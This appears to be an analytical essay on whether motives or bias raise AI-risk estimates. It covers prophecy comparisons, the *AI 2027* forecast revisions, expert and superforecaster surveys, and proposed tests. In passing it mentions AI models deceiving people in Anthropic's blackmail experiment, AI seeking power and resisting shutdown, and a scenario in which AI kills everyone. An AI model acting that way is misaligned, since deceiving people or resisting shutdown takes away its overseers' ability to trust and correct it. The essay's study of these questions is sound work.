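Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate for a prophet, since he gave early warning, founded an institute and gathered a community around his writings. He differs from a prophet in that he publishes arguments rather than claiming a source of knowledge that others lack. Plenty of people read those arguments and reject his estimate, including Hinton, who is also worried. The difference is smaller for someone who can't follow the arguments and trusts him instead. If a hundred people have taken their 95% from Yudkowsky, their agreement is weak evidence because they are all repeating one estimate, but this doesn't make his argument any better or worse.

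The idea of a chosen few fits AI pessimists poorly. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, quotes researchers' notes on a flying-saucer group near Chicago that was expecting a great flood. In the notes, a member tells five teenage boys who visited in December 1954 that only 144,000 people will be saved and that they are among them. Someone who expects to be saved has a reason to want the flood to come. A pessimist who is right about AI dies with everyone else, so the rewards that critics describe come from believing in the danger or warning about it, and they end if the disaster happens. The idea fits optimists better. Thelot asks who could afford to upload themselves, and expects that it would be an elite.

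Thelot casts superintelligence as the Antichrist, who deceives people and gathers power before the last battle. Pessimists do expect a dangerous AI to deceive people, but they don't think it would be evil. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (Noema, 2024), Moynihan suggests a closer medieval parallel. Theologians such as William of Ockham were troubled by the idea that God could do anything, and they distinguished the orderly way God had acted from everything God might do. Moynihan compares this with the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence.

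Researchers can test whether AI models deceive people, as Anthropic's blackmail experiment began to do, so people don't have to judge the claim by its resemblance to scripture. The resemblance may still help explain why the story of a scheming machine spreads so easily. People might remember it better than a duller route to catastrophe, such as companies gradually handing decisions to AI until nobody can take them back, and so overestimate the risk of scheming.

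### Apocalypse and extinction

The comparison fails most clearly on salvation. In a religious apocalypse, God punishes the wicked, rewards the faithful and puts the world right. If human beings go extinct, nobody is judged, and the universe carries on without us. Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, argues that the idea is modern and nearly the opposite of a religious apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order, while extinction, as he puts it, "heralds only the ending of sense". A frightened or lonely person can find comfort in believing that an apocalypse is coming, but it's harder to see what comfort they could find in expecting extinction.

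Moynihan doesn't think this shows that the pessimists are free of religious influence. Some of them hope that an aligned AI will settle every question and fill the universe with conscious minds, much as Christians expected a thousand years of happiness on Earth. He suspects he gave in to the same temptation at the end of his own book.

He explains how this happens through a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was just the Christian story of salvation with God removed, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a reasonable idea in its own right. Blumenberg argued that Christianity had taught people to expect an answer about where history was going, and when the promised end didn't come, they stretched the idea of progress to supply one.

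If Blumenberg's account also fits AI, a listener should be most suspicious where pessimists answer questions that religion used to answer. Hubinger's claim that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is not of this kind, because it describes the state of a research programme. Old religious expectations may be influencing someone who says that an aligned AI would bring history to a perfect conclusion. But that hope mostly affects how much a person thinks is at stake. The future happiness that Bostrom pictures as oceans of teardrops makes extinction a greater loss without making it any more likely.

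Moynihan held a post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has a stake in people taking extinction seriously. He concludes that the religious echoes are a reason to watch for distortions, but that the risks are still "very real". His distinction removes one reason for dismissing a prediction of extinction, but doesn't show that any such prediction is true.

Of the similarities, ritual has the least bearing on whether a group's beliefs are true. The Berkeley Solstice was a ritual, but so is a minute's silence for soldiers who died in a real war. Ceremonies can keep people in a group they might otherwise leave, so they are relevant to whether members feel free to change their minds.

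A prediction with a date can be proven wrong when the date passes. Most of the people whose estimates opened this discussion gave no date. Hubinger's "within a decade" is an exception, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues put a year in the title of their scenario, *AI 2027*. They therefore look more like doomsday preachers than Yudkowsky does, but they are also easier to hold to account.

### After the flood that didn't come

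Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area, led the flying-saucer group. She said that beings from space had told her a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that saucers would pick up her followers beforehand. The psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group, pretending to believe. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no saucer came, Martin received a new message saying the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began to seek converts.

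Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when things they believe or know conflict. Someone who has given up a great deal for a prophecy can't easily accept that it was false, and feels better if she can persuade other people that it was true. If AI pessimists behaved like this, they would try harder to persuade others after an uneventful 2027.

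Kelly read the researchers' own notes, which an archive had recently unsealed, and disputes almost every part of the account. The group had been recruiting for months. In August, Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that apparently none of them published it, but Kelly found it in a magazine's September issue. In early December a cemetery-plot salesman came to the door, and Martin and another member taught him for over an hour. On 18 December, after a saucer had failed to arrive when first predicted, Martin taught an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. Festinger and his colleagues treated the salesman's visit as part of a quiet period and the sergeant's as a sign of new zeal. Kelly says that after the flood failed to come, Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped.

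The researchers had also interfered. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and on the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Martin wrote the message that called off the flood only after Riecken went back in and announced that his faith had returned.

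Laughead had recently lost his job for preaching Martin's teachings. His speech is grounds for caution about costly signals like Coxon's equity, because someone who has made a sacrifice also has a reason to avoid finding out that he was wrong.

Other studies mostly support Kelly on recruitment. He cites a Pentecostal group that didn't seek more converts after its predicted apocalypse didn't happen, and research on Jehovah's Witnesses, whose recruiting suffered after failed dates. Whether groups survive is less settled. J. Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson both reviewed earlier cases and concluded that many do. Kelly answers that scholars overlook the groups that vanished, and that two of Melton's five examples of survival had fallen apart immediately. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, which notes that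 not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the older work.

A critic therefore can't assume that pessimists will become more fervent if a predicted date passes without disaster. They might lose interest or work out where they went wrong. We could use their behaviour to judge how far to trust their next forecast, but not whether the last one was right. Martin's prediction of a flood would have been just as false if her followers had gone on preaching for fifty years.

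### How the authors of *AI 2027* have moved their dates

In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one ending it kills everyone by mid-2030. Newspapers reported in January 2026 that the authors had pushed back their timeline. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the new dates as the early 2030s for AI that can code by itself and 2034 for superintelligence.

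*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several newspapers compared an old most likely year with a new median, the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose Ruth gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next eight years 8%, and everything after that the remaining 16%. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2031. A journalist who hears the first number one year and the second the next will report a four-year delay, though Ruth hasn't changed her mind. The complaint is fair, but the authors admit they hadn't reported their old medians prominently, and they had put 2027 in the title of the earlier work.

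The forecast dates did move somewhat later that winter, and Kokotajlo said so. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had been slower than their scenario described. By April the dates were moving earlier, because new models were completing longer programming tasks than the forecasters had expected (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly closer again. The largest change came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

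| 2026 | What the authors announced | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Their timelines are "a bit longer" than at publication | Later | Irish Examiner |
| February | Measured progress is about 65% as fast as in the scenario | Later | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| April | For AI that can replace a company's programmers, Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Earlier | AI Futures Project |
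| August | Progress is 70–90% as fast as in the scenario | Slightly earlier | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| November | AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | Earlier | Lifland and colleagues |

The rows refer to different milestones, and all of them concern when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it will kill anyone. Still, they don't look like a prophet's record. The dates have moved in both directions, and the forecasters gave reasons each time. They also reported that China had not brought its AI projects together as they predicted, and that the AI companies' security was weaker than in the scenario. In November they reported that even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance to what METR's figures now implied, so their model had been too cautious.

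A sceptic can still find grounds for suspicion. The authors assess their own work, and in August they conceded that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing some of their model's numbers. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold, a wide range to rely on for so large a change. We don't know whether equally uncertain good news would have moved the authors as far in the other direction.

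The main test will come at the end of 2027. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so if the date passes without the event, the forecasters could say that a pause prevented it. That would be a good defence if companies had paused, because outsiders could check whether they had. Martin also said that the disaster had been called off, but she credited her group's goodness, which nobody could measure.

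### Two hundred failed predictions

Critics can set aside any resemblance in prophets and rituals and still argue from the record of failed predictions. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. It hasn't ended, so every past prediction was wrong, and the next one will probably be wrong too. This is an argument from a reference class, the set of past cases we compare a new claim with to judge how likely it is.

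Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a chance of 1 in *n* + 2. With 200 failures, that is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%, far below the one in ten that makes someone a pessimist. But the rule treats the 200 predictions as separate tests, and most of them come from people in three related religions, many of whom were interpreting the same books. We learn from repeated failures of one method that it is unreliable, but we learn very little about other methods. If we instead count the list as five different methods of prediction, each of which failed, the rule gives a sixth method a chance of 1 in 7, or about 14%. The answer depends heavily on what we count, and 14% is not a better estimate of the danger from AI than 0.5%.

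Pessimists also reply that no one could have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction, so any list of past predictions would contain only failures, whether such predictions are right one time in ten or one time in a million. The reply is sound for predictions of extinction, but many of the failed prophets predicted things that survivors would have noticed, such as a flood, the return of Christ or the landing of a flying saucer, and those failures do count against them. Even where the reply works, it only stops the record from being evidence against extinction and does not provide evidence for it.

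Another reply is that AI risk belongs with scientific warnings. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Scientists found a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to phase the gases out. Physicists have warned of nuclear war since 1945. It hasn't happened, but the weapons exist, and few people think the warnings were foolish. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail at midnight. Companies spent heavily on repairs and very little broke, even in some countries that had done much less, so people still argue about whether the danger was exaggerated.

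This class is more favorable to the pessimists, but they can't count only the warnings that proved right. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and he was badly wrong. The ozone and computer warnings concerned disasters that most people would have survived. The chemists could also test their gases in a laboratory, whereas nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence.

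Other reference classes give different answers. A critic can choose past forecasts about AI, many of which promised too much too soon, although *AI 2027* has recently erred in the other direction. A pessimist can choose meetings between a society and a far more powerful newcomer, such as the Aztecs' encounter with the Spanish, which often ended terribly for the weaker side.

A listener's estimate of AI risk depends heavily on whether she classes it with religious predictions or with scientific warnings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that religious predictions come true 0.5% of the time, and scientific warnings of catastrophe come true 20% of the time if nobody acts on them. If she thinks AI risk is equally likely to belong to either class, she should put it at about 10%. If she is 90% sure that it belongs with the religious predictions, she should put it at about 2.5%.

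To choose well, she needs to know why the religious predictions failed. Neither scripture nor messages from space gave people information about floods, and the failure had nothing to do with believers singing together or admiring their leader. So the useful comparison is between methods. Pessimists have experiments on current models, which are better evidence than Martin had, but to get from those models to a superintelligence they rely on arguments that nobody has been able to test. To judge that last step, she has to examine the arguments themselves, which the reference class was supposed to make unnecessary.

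## Is there evidence that these motives raise risk estimates?

Testing directly whether purpose, attention or money raises people's p(doom) would require estimates from the same people before and after they got the reward, and from similar people who didn't get it. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Researchers have instead compared groups that already differed, and studied weeks-long arguments between people with very different estimates. Most of their results concern the second step of the argument from motives, that rewards move people toward the belief or attract those who already hold it. A few concern the third step, that the estimates are too high.

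### An hour with Nate Soares

The Harvard event whose audience began with a median of around 50% comes closest to a before-and-after test. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took audience questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, 89 people filled in the same anonymous form before and after. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, although 54 of them didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

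The audience had heard an argument without being rewarded for accepting it. Learning explains the pattern fairly well, since the newcomers were hearing points that the others had already taken into account. Social pressure could also explain it, because people without a settled view are easier to sway in a room full of worried people, and an anonymous form only partly removes that pressure. We can't infer from either explanation how a year of praise would affect a researcher's risk estimates.

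Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about AI risk gave estimates no higher than newcomers did. This counts a little against the critics, because we might have expected a difference if long involvement pushed people's estimates up. But everyone there had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so even the newcomers were probably more worried than most people.

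### Safety researchers and other AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
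|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups are far apart on whether people exaggerate the danger, but much closer on whether researchers should be concerned about it.

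All four usual explanations fit the gap in the first row. A safety researcher who agreed that the risks are overstated would be admitting that her job matters less than she thought, so she has a motive to disagree. She also probably wouldn't have taken the job if she had already believed the risks were overstated, which would be a selection effect. She may have studied the problem for years and know something the others don't. Or the academics and engineers may never have come across the main arguments.

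Field favours the last explanation. He asked people how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the name for the pessimists' argument that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to seek power and resist shutdown. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this term well thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

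But people who know a movement's vocabulary are more likely to believe its claims, whether or not the claims are true. People who can define transubstantiation are more likely than others to be Catholic, and many of them learned the word because they were already Catholic. Similarly, someone worried about AI will read about it and pick up the terms. The safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields.

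Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. None of them changed people's views by much. If the academics doubted the danger only because nobody had explained it to them, the warnings should have had more effect. Five minutes of reading is not much, though, and the Harvard newcomers did change their views after an hour.

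The safety researchers' averages also come from very few people. All nine averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also paid for the survey. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, so the academics who answered may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

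### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, collected probability estimates in a larger project, a tournament held from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters have an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a wider class of AI catastrophes, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

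The participants had months to discuss their reasons, and the organisers paid them for being persuasive, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation that critics of the pessimists could cite. They say the stalemate would be puzzling if everyone had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views once there is little risk of "embarrassing accuracy feedback". The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, for which forecasts could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

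This is the best published evidence that motivated reasoning raises estimates of AI risk, but it can also be explained without motivated reasoning. Pessimists expect the danger to come from AI more capable than anything that existed in 2022, so they had no particular reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. Similarly, two doctors can disagree about whether a 25-year-old smoker will get lung cancer by 70 and still agree about his health next year. Superforecasters also got no early feedback on their forecasts for 2100, so if the lack of feedback left pessimists free to believe what they liked, it left superforecasters free to do so too.

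The pessimists' mistake about other people may not show much bias either. Suppose 80 people put the risk at 0.4% and 20 put it at 25%, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with them. The 80 will guess the group's median correctly and the 20 will be badly wrong, although all 100 made the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that the people who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of risk. The same arithmetic may explain this result, or these people may be better judges generally. Selection could also produce the pessimists' mistake, since a pessimist who spends her days among other pessimists would overestimate the alarm elsewhere.

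The tournament's participants were a highly selected group. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If less worried experts were more likely to leave because they thought months of debate about the end of the world was a poor use of their time, those who stayed would have been more worried than experts in general.

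The estimates for other dangers are harder for the critics to explain. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. A researcher who gets her sense of purpose from AI has no similar motive to overestimate the risk of nuclear war. One commenter on the announcement calculated that specialists on nuclear war put the chance that it causes extinction at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. For AI, the experts' estimate of 3% was about eight times the superforecasters'. The proportional gap was therefore almost as large for nuclear war, which had none of AI's recent money and publicity.

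A critic could answer that specialists on nuclear war also want to feel important, and that effective altruists find meaning in fighting any threat to humanity. That may be true, but it makes the charge less specific to AI. It's at least as likely that specialists in any danger think more than other people about how it could happen, or that such work attracts people who see the world as fragile.

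### Scoring the near-term forecasts

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and both groups had underestimated AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
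| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, so the superforecasters' ignorance explains at least part of the gap in how fast the two groups expected AI to improve. But the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the real price was $7.50. The experts also made the larger error about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. They expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only in AI. Since predicting cheap hydrogen doesn't give anyone a chance to save the world, this pattern looks more like specialists' general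 faith in their own subject than a wish for catastrophe.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant relationship with estimates of long-term risk. If the pessimists' motives had made them careless about evidence in general, the people with the highest estimates should have scored worse, but they didn't. However, people can be careful about everything except the belief that gives their lives meaning, and most of these questions had nothing to do with that belief. The typical participant also did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change, so the scores are a poor guide to anyone's judgement about 2100.

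The scores also don't establish the right p(doom), which the third step requires. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction by AI are much too unreliable to use, and that readers would ignore someone's 80% estimate for an alien landing unless they saw the evidence. If that's right, we can't use the superforecasters' 0.38% as the correct answer to judge the experts against.

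### Two months of argument

Some readers suspected that the tournament's participants hadn't engaged with each other enough. The institute tested this, among other explanations, in a follow-up with 22 people in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the method adversarial collaboration, which requires people who disagree to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while the eleven people concerned about AI spent a median of 31.

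The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them can't explain much of the remaining gap. Both sides also expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group.

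The concerned thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics thought this wouldn't happen until 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned started from what had happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived, and they were more willing to trust arguments with many steps. The groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% and 40%, when the question covered the next thousand years and included disasters short of extinction.

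All of this could have happened without either side wanting its answer. A taste for long theoretical arguments can lead someone both to a high estimate and into AI safety. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason for the stalemate, but they didn't test for it. Members of the concerned group were also chosen for their views, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

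The timing provides a small, accidental test of Ng's account, in which attention makes people more alarmist. GPT-4 had just come out, newspapers were full of warnings about AI, and in May many of the field's leading figures signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Worrying about AI had never brought more public attention. But six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously. Someone who wants the problem solved should react that way. This is weak evidence against Ng's account, though, because the group was tiny and the attention mostly went to other people.

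Another finding fits the story of Ruth and her lunches. Both groups said that seeing their own peers change their minds was one of the things most likely to change theirs by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mainly treat this as information, since if colleagues they trust have all changed their minds, those colleagues have probably learned something. But people may also just want to agree with their friends, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

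### Where forecasters stood in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its latest results on AGI, from April and May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters were more cautious than the experts about AI progress, but their median date for AGI is now slightly earlier.

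The panel also includes 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier. They rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them roughly in half. Superforecasters don't generally depend on AI safety for their income or sense of purpose, so it's hard to attribute this change to the rewards of raising alarm. More likely, they had underrated AI and were correcting themselves.

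But people can come to see AI as more powerful without becoming pessimists. Most experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. These answers don't settle what they think about extinction, because someone could expect a good outcome and still see a one in ten chance of a terrible one.

### Children left alone

None of these studies changed people's feelings to see whether their risk estimates would change too, but an experiment on a different subject did. In *No Child Left Alone*, Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) investigated why Americans think it so dangerous to leave a child unsupervised. One case that prompted the research involved a low-paid mother whom the authorities treated as a criminal for letting her daughter do something fairly safe. The researchers recall in WGBH's *Why do we judge parents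 for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk* (2016) that people seemed angry with her for not being a full-time mother, but talked about danger instead.

Schneier on Security's *Confusing Security Risks with Moral Judgments* (2016) describes a study in which participants read short stories about a child on her own and rated the danger she was in. In one, a ten-month-old slept for 15 minutes in a car in a cool underground garage. In another, an eight-year-old spent an hour in a Starbucks a block away from her parent. Within each story, the researchers changed only the reason for the parent's absence. Participants thought the child was in significantly more danger when the parent had gone to meet a lover than when the parent had left her unintentionally. Ratings for other reasons fell in between, and danger ratings rose with ratings of how immoral the parent's behaviour was.

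A participant might reason that a parent who sneaks off to meet a lover is careless in other ways too. But participants also judged a child left on purpose to be in more danger than one left by accident. Newsday's *Where are their parents?* points out that the child left on purpose is almost certainly safer, because the parent can make sure she has a phone and knows when to expect them back. The researchers also let some participants say separately whether the mother had done wrong, expecting this to take the disapproval out of the risk estimate. In PsyPost's *New study examines why parents have become so afraid*, Thomas says that "just the opposite happened", and the estimates of danger became even more inflated.

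So people can turn moral disapproval into a factual estimate without noticing. Someone who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are gambling with other people's lives might estimate the risk at 30% partly because 5% would feel like excusing them. If Thomas and colleagues' surprising result also holds for AI, asking her to condemn the companies first would increase this bias.

The experiment differs from the AI case in many other ways. The participants disapproved of a stranger, and their answers brought them no purpose, money or fame, so the experiment supports the idea that moral feeling biases risk estimates but doesn't test whether rewards do. They also quickly judged an ordinary situation, whereas an AI researcher may have spent years on her estimate. And some people who dislike AI companies, including Ball, dismiss talk of extinction rather than giving it a high probability.

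Someone could repeat the experiment with AI by describing the same system twice, once as the product of a firm racing to beat its rivals and once as that of a medical charity. Both descriptions would have to specify exactly the same safety precautions. Otherwise participants could reasonably expect the firm to take fewer precautions, and a higher risk estimate for its system would not be evidence of bias.

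### Tests that could separate the explanations

Any such test has to ask its question the same way throughout, because the wording can change estimates more than any likely motive would. When the 2022 tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages, which is the difference between 1% and one in a hundred million. One of the institute's employees expects the effect to be smaller for experts, but nobody knows how much smaller.

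The easiest test is to compare anonymous and public answers. A researcher could ask 200 people in AI safety for their p(doom) and tell a random half that their answers will be published with their names. If the named half gave higher numbers, lying or pressure from colleagues would be a likely cause. The test would also have to include people outside AI safety, since an engineer whose colleagues ridicule estimates of 30% might give a lower number under her own name.

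People's public positions can differ from their private beliefs. In 2023, more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, heard from 37 of the early signatories and found that most didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". These signatories sounded more alarmed in public than they were in private, the reverse of what Coxon alleges about executives at AI companies.

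An anonymous form can't reveal sincere self-deception, because Ruth would write 30% on either form if she had talked herself into believing that number. To detect it, researchers would have to follow people as they enter and leave the field, along with a group that studies the same arguments without taking a job in the field. The table shows what each explanation predicts about people's estimates.

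| If the main cause is | After joining the field | After leaving it | Outsiders who study the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Rise | Fall | Change little |
| A selection effect | Start high and stay there | Stay high | Change little |
| Knowledge that only insiders have | Rise | Stay high | Change little |
| Ignorance among outsiders | Rise, if they hadn't studied the arguments before | Stay high | Rise |

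The first and third rows differ only in what happens when people leave, so the people who leave matter most, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Someone may leave AI safety because her estimate has already fallen, so the researchers would need to survey everyone regularly to see whether the fall came before the departure. Someone who leaves for an AI company gets new motives with the job. The best cases would be people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's move to another city.

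The Forecasting Research Institute could do part of this with its panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project. The institute reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* that it asked the panel how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population. If it repeats that question and records when members change jobs, it can compare their answers before and after the change.

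Forecasts with dates provide another check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey that asked people to predict the year's developments in advance. The 2022 tournament also has questions that resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Scores like these can show who understands how AI is developing, but not who is right about extinction, because a pessimist could predict benchmark results very well and still exaggerate the danger.

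A more revealing method is to have people say in advance how far a result would move them. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned forecaster who starts at 25% and names an event that has a one in five chance of happening. She says her estimate will drop to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Suppose Ruth makes this commitment and the reassuring event happens. If she then finds a flaw in the result and stays at 25%, that will be better evidence for the critics than any they have produced so far. The sceptic in their example starts at 1% and rises to 3.37% after bad news, so the same method would expose a sceptic who refused to move.

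The missing test of the rewards themselves wouldn't be hard to run either. An institute could collect confidential estimates from 200 safety researchers, randomly choose 100, and arrange interviews and speaking invitations for them. A year later, it would ask all 200 for new estimates. Both groups would have seen the same advances in AI, so if the chosen researchers' estimates rose more than the others', the attention would almost certainly be the reason.

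## What motives pull the other way?

The argument from motives usually leaves out the motives for giving low estimates. Many pessimists have strong reasons to want to be wrong, and there are many people who play down the danger whose money, companies or reputations would suffer if it were real. An experiment that gave some safety researchers more interviews would measure only one of the motives acting on them.

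### Wanting to be wrong

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, spent most of his career untroubled by the danger. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recounts reading Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his research while "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first searched for its mistakes. By the summer of 2023 he expected human-level AI in five to twenty years, instead of the decades or centuries he had once predicted. He then had to ask whether his research since 1986 was dangerous. He had a 20-month-old grandchild, and some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away.

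Bengio opens his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by saying he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Pride in his field and love for his grandchild both gave him reasons to keep his old view, but he gave it up. Raising the alarm brought him new attention, including a hearing at the US Senate, but he was already one of the most famous people in AI. However, he wrote his account after changing his mind, and he grants that biases probably still affect his thinking.

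Less famous people describe more ordinary misery. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a Londoner who posts as tobyj remembers waking most mornings in February 2023 with a vague sense of doom, and picturing swarms of killer drones over the rooftops. He admits that the winter dark and his project's lack of future funding may have contributed. He also met a PhD student whose lab gave him no reward for worrying about AI. It dismissed the danger as science fiction, which made him feel "really lonely and a bit crazy". A year later the student had quit the PhD and felt much better, but he still thought AI was likely to kill him.

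Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology site Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. He discussed the results on an 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. The median respondent picked six psychological difficulties from a list. Among respondents, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or depression.

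These figures don't show that fear of AI was the cause. Some respondents work on factory farming, and young researchers in other fields report similar strain. In a Nature survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns.

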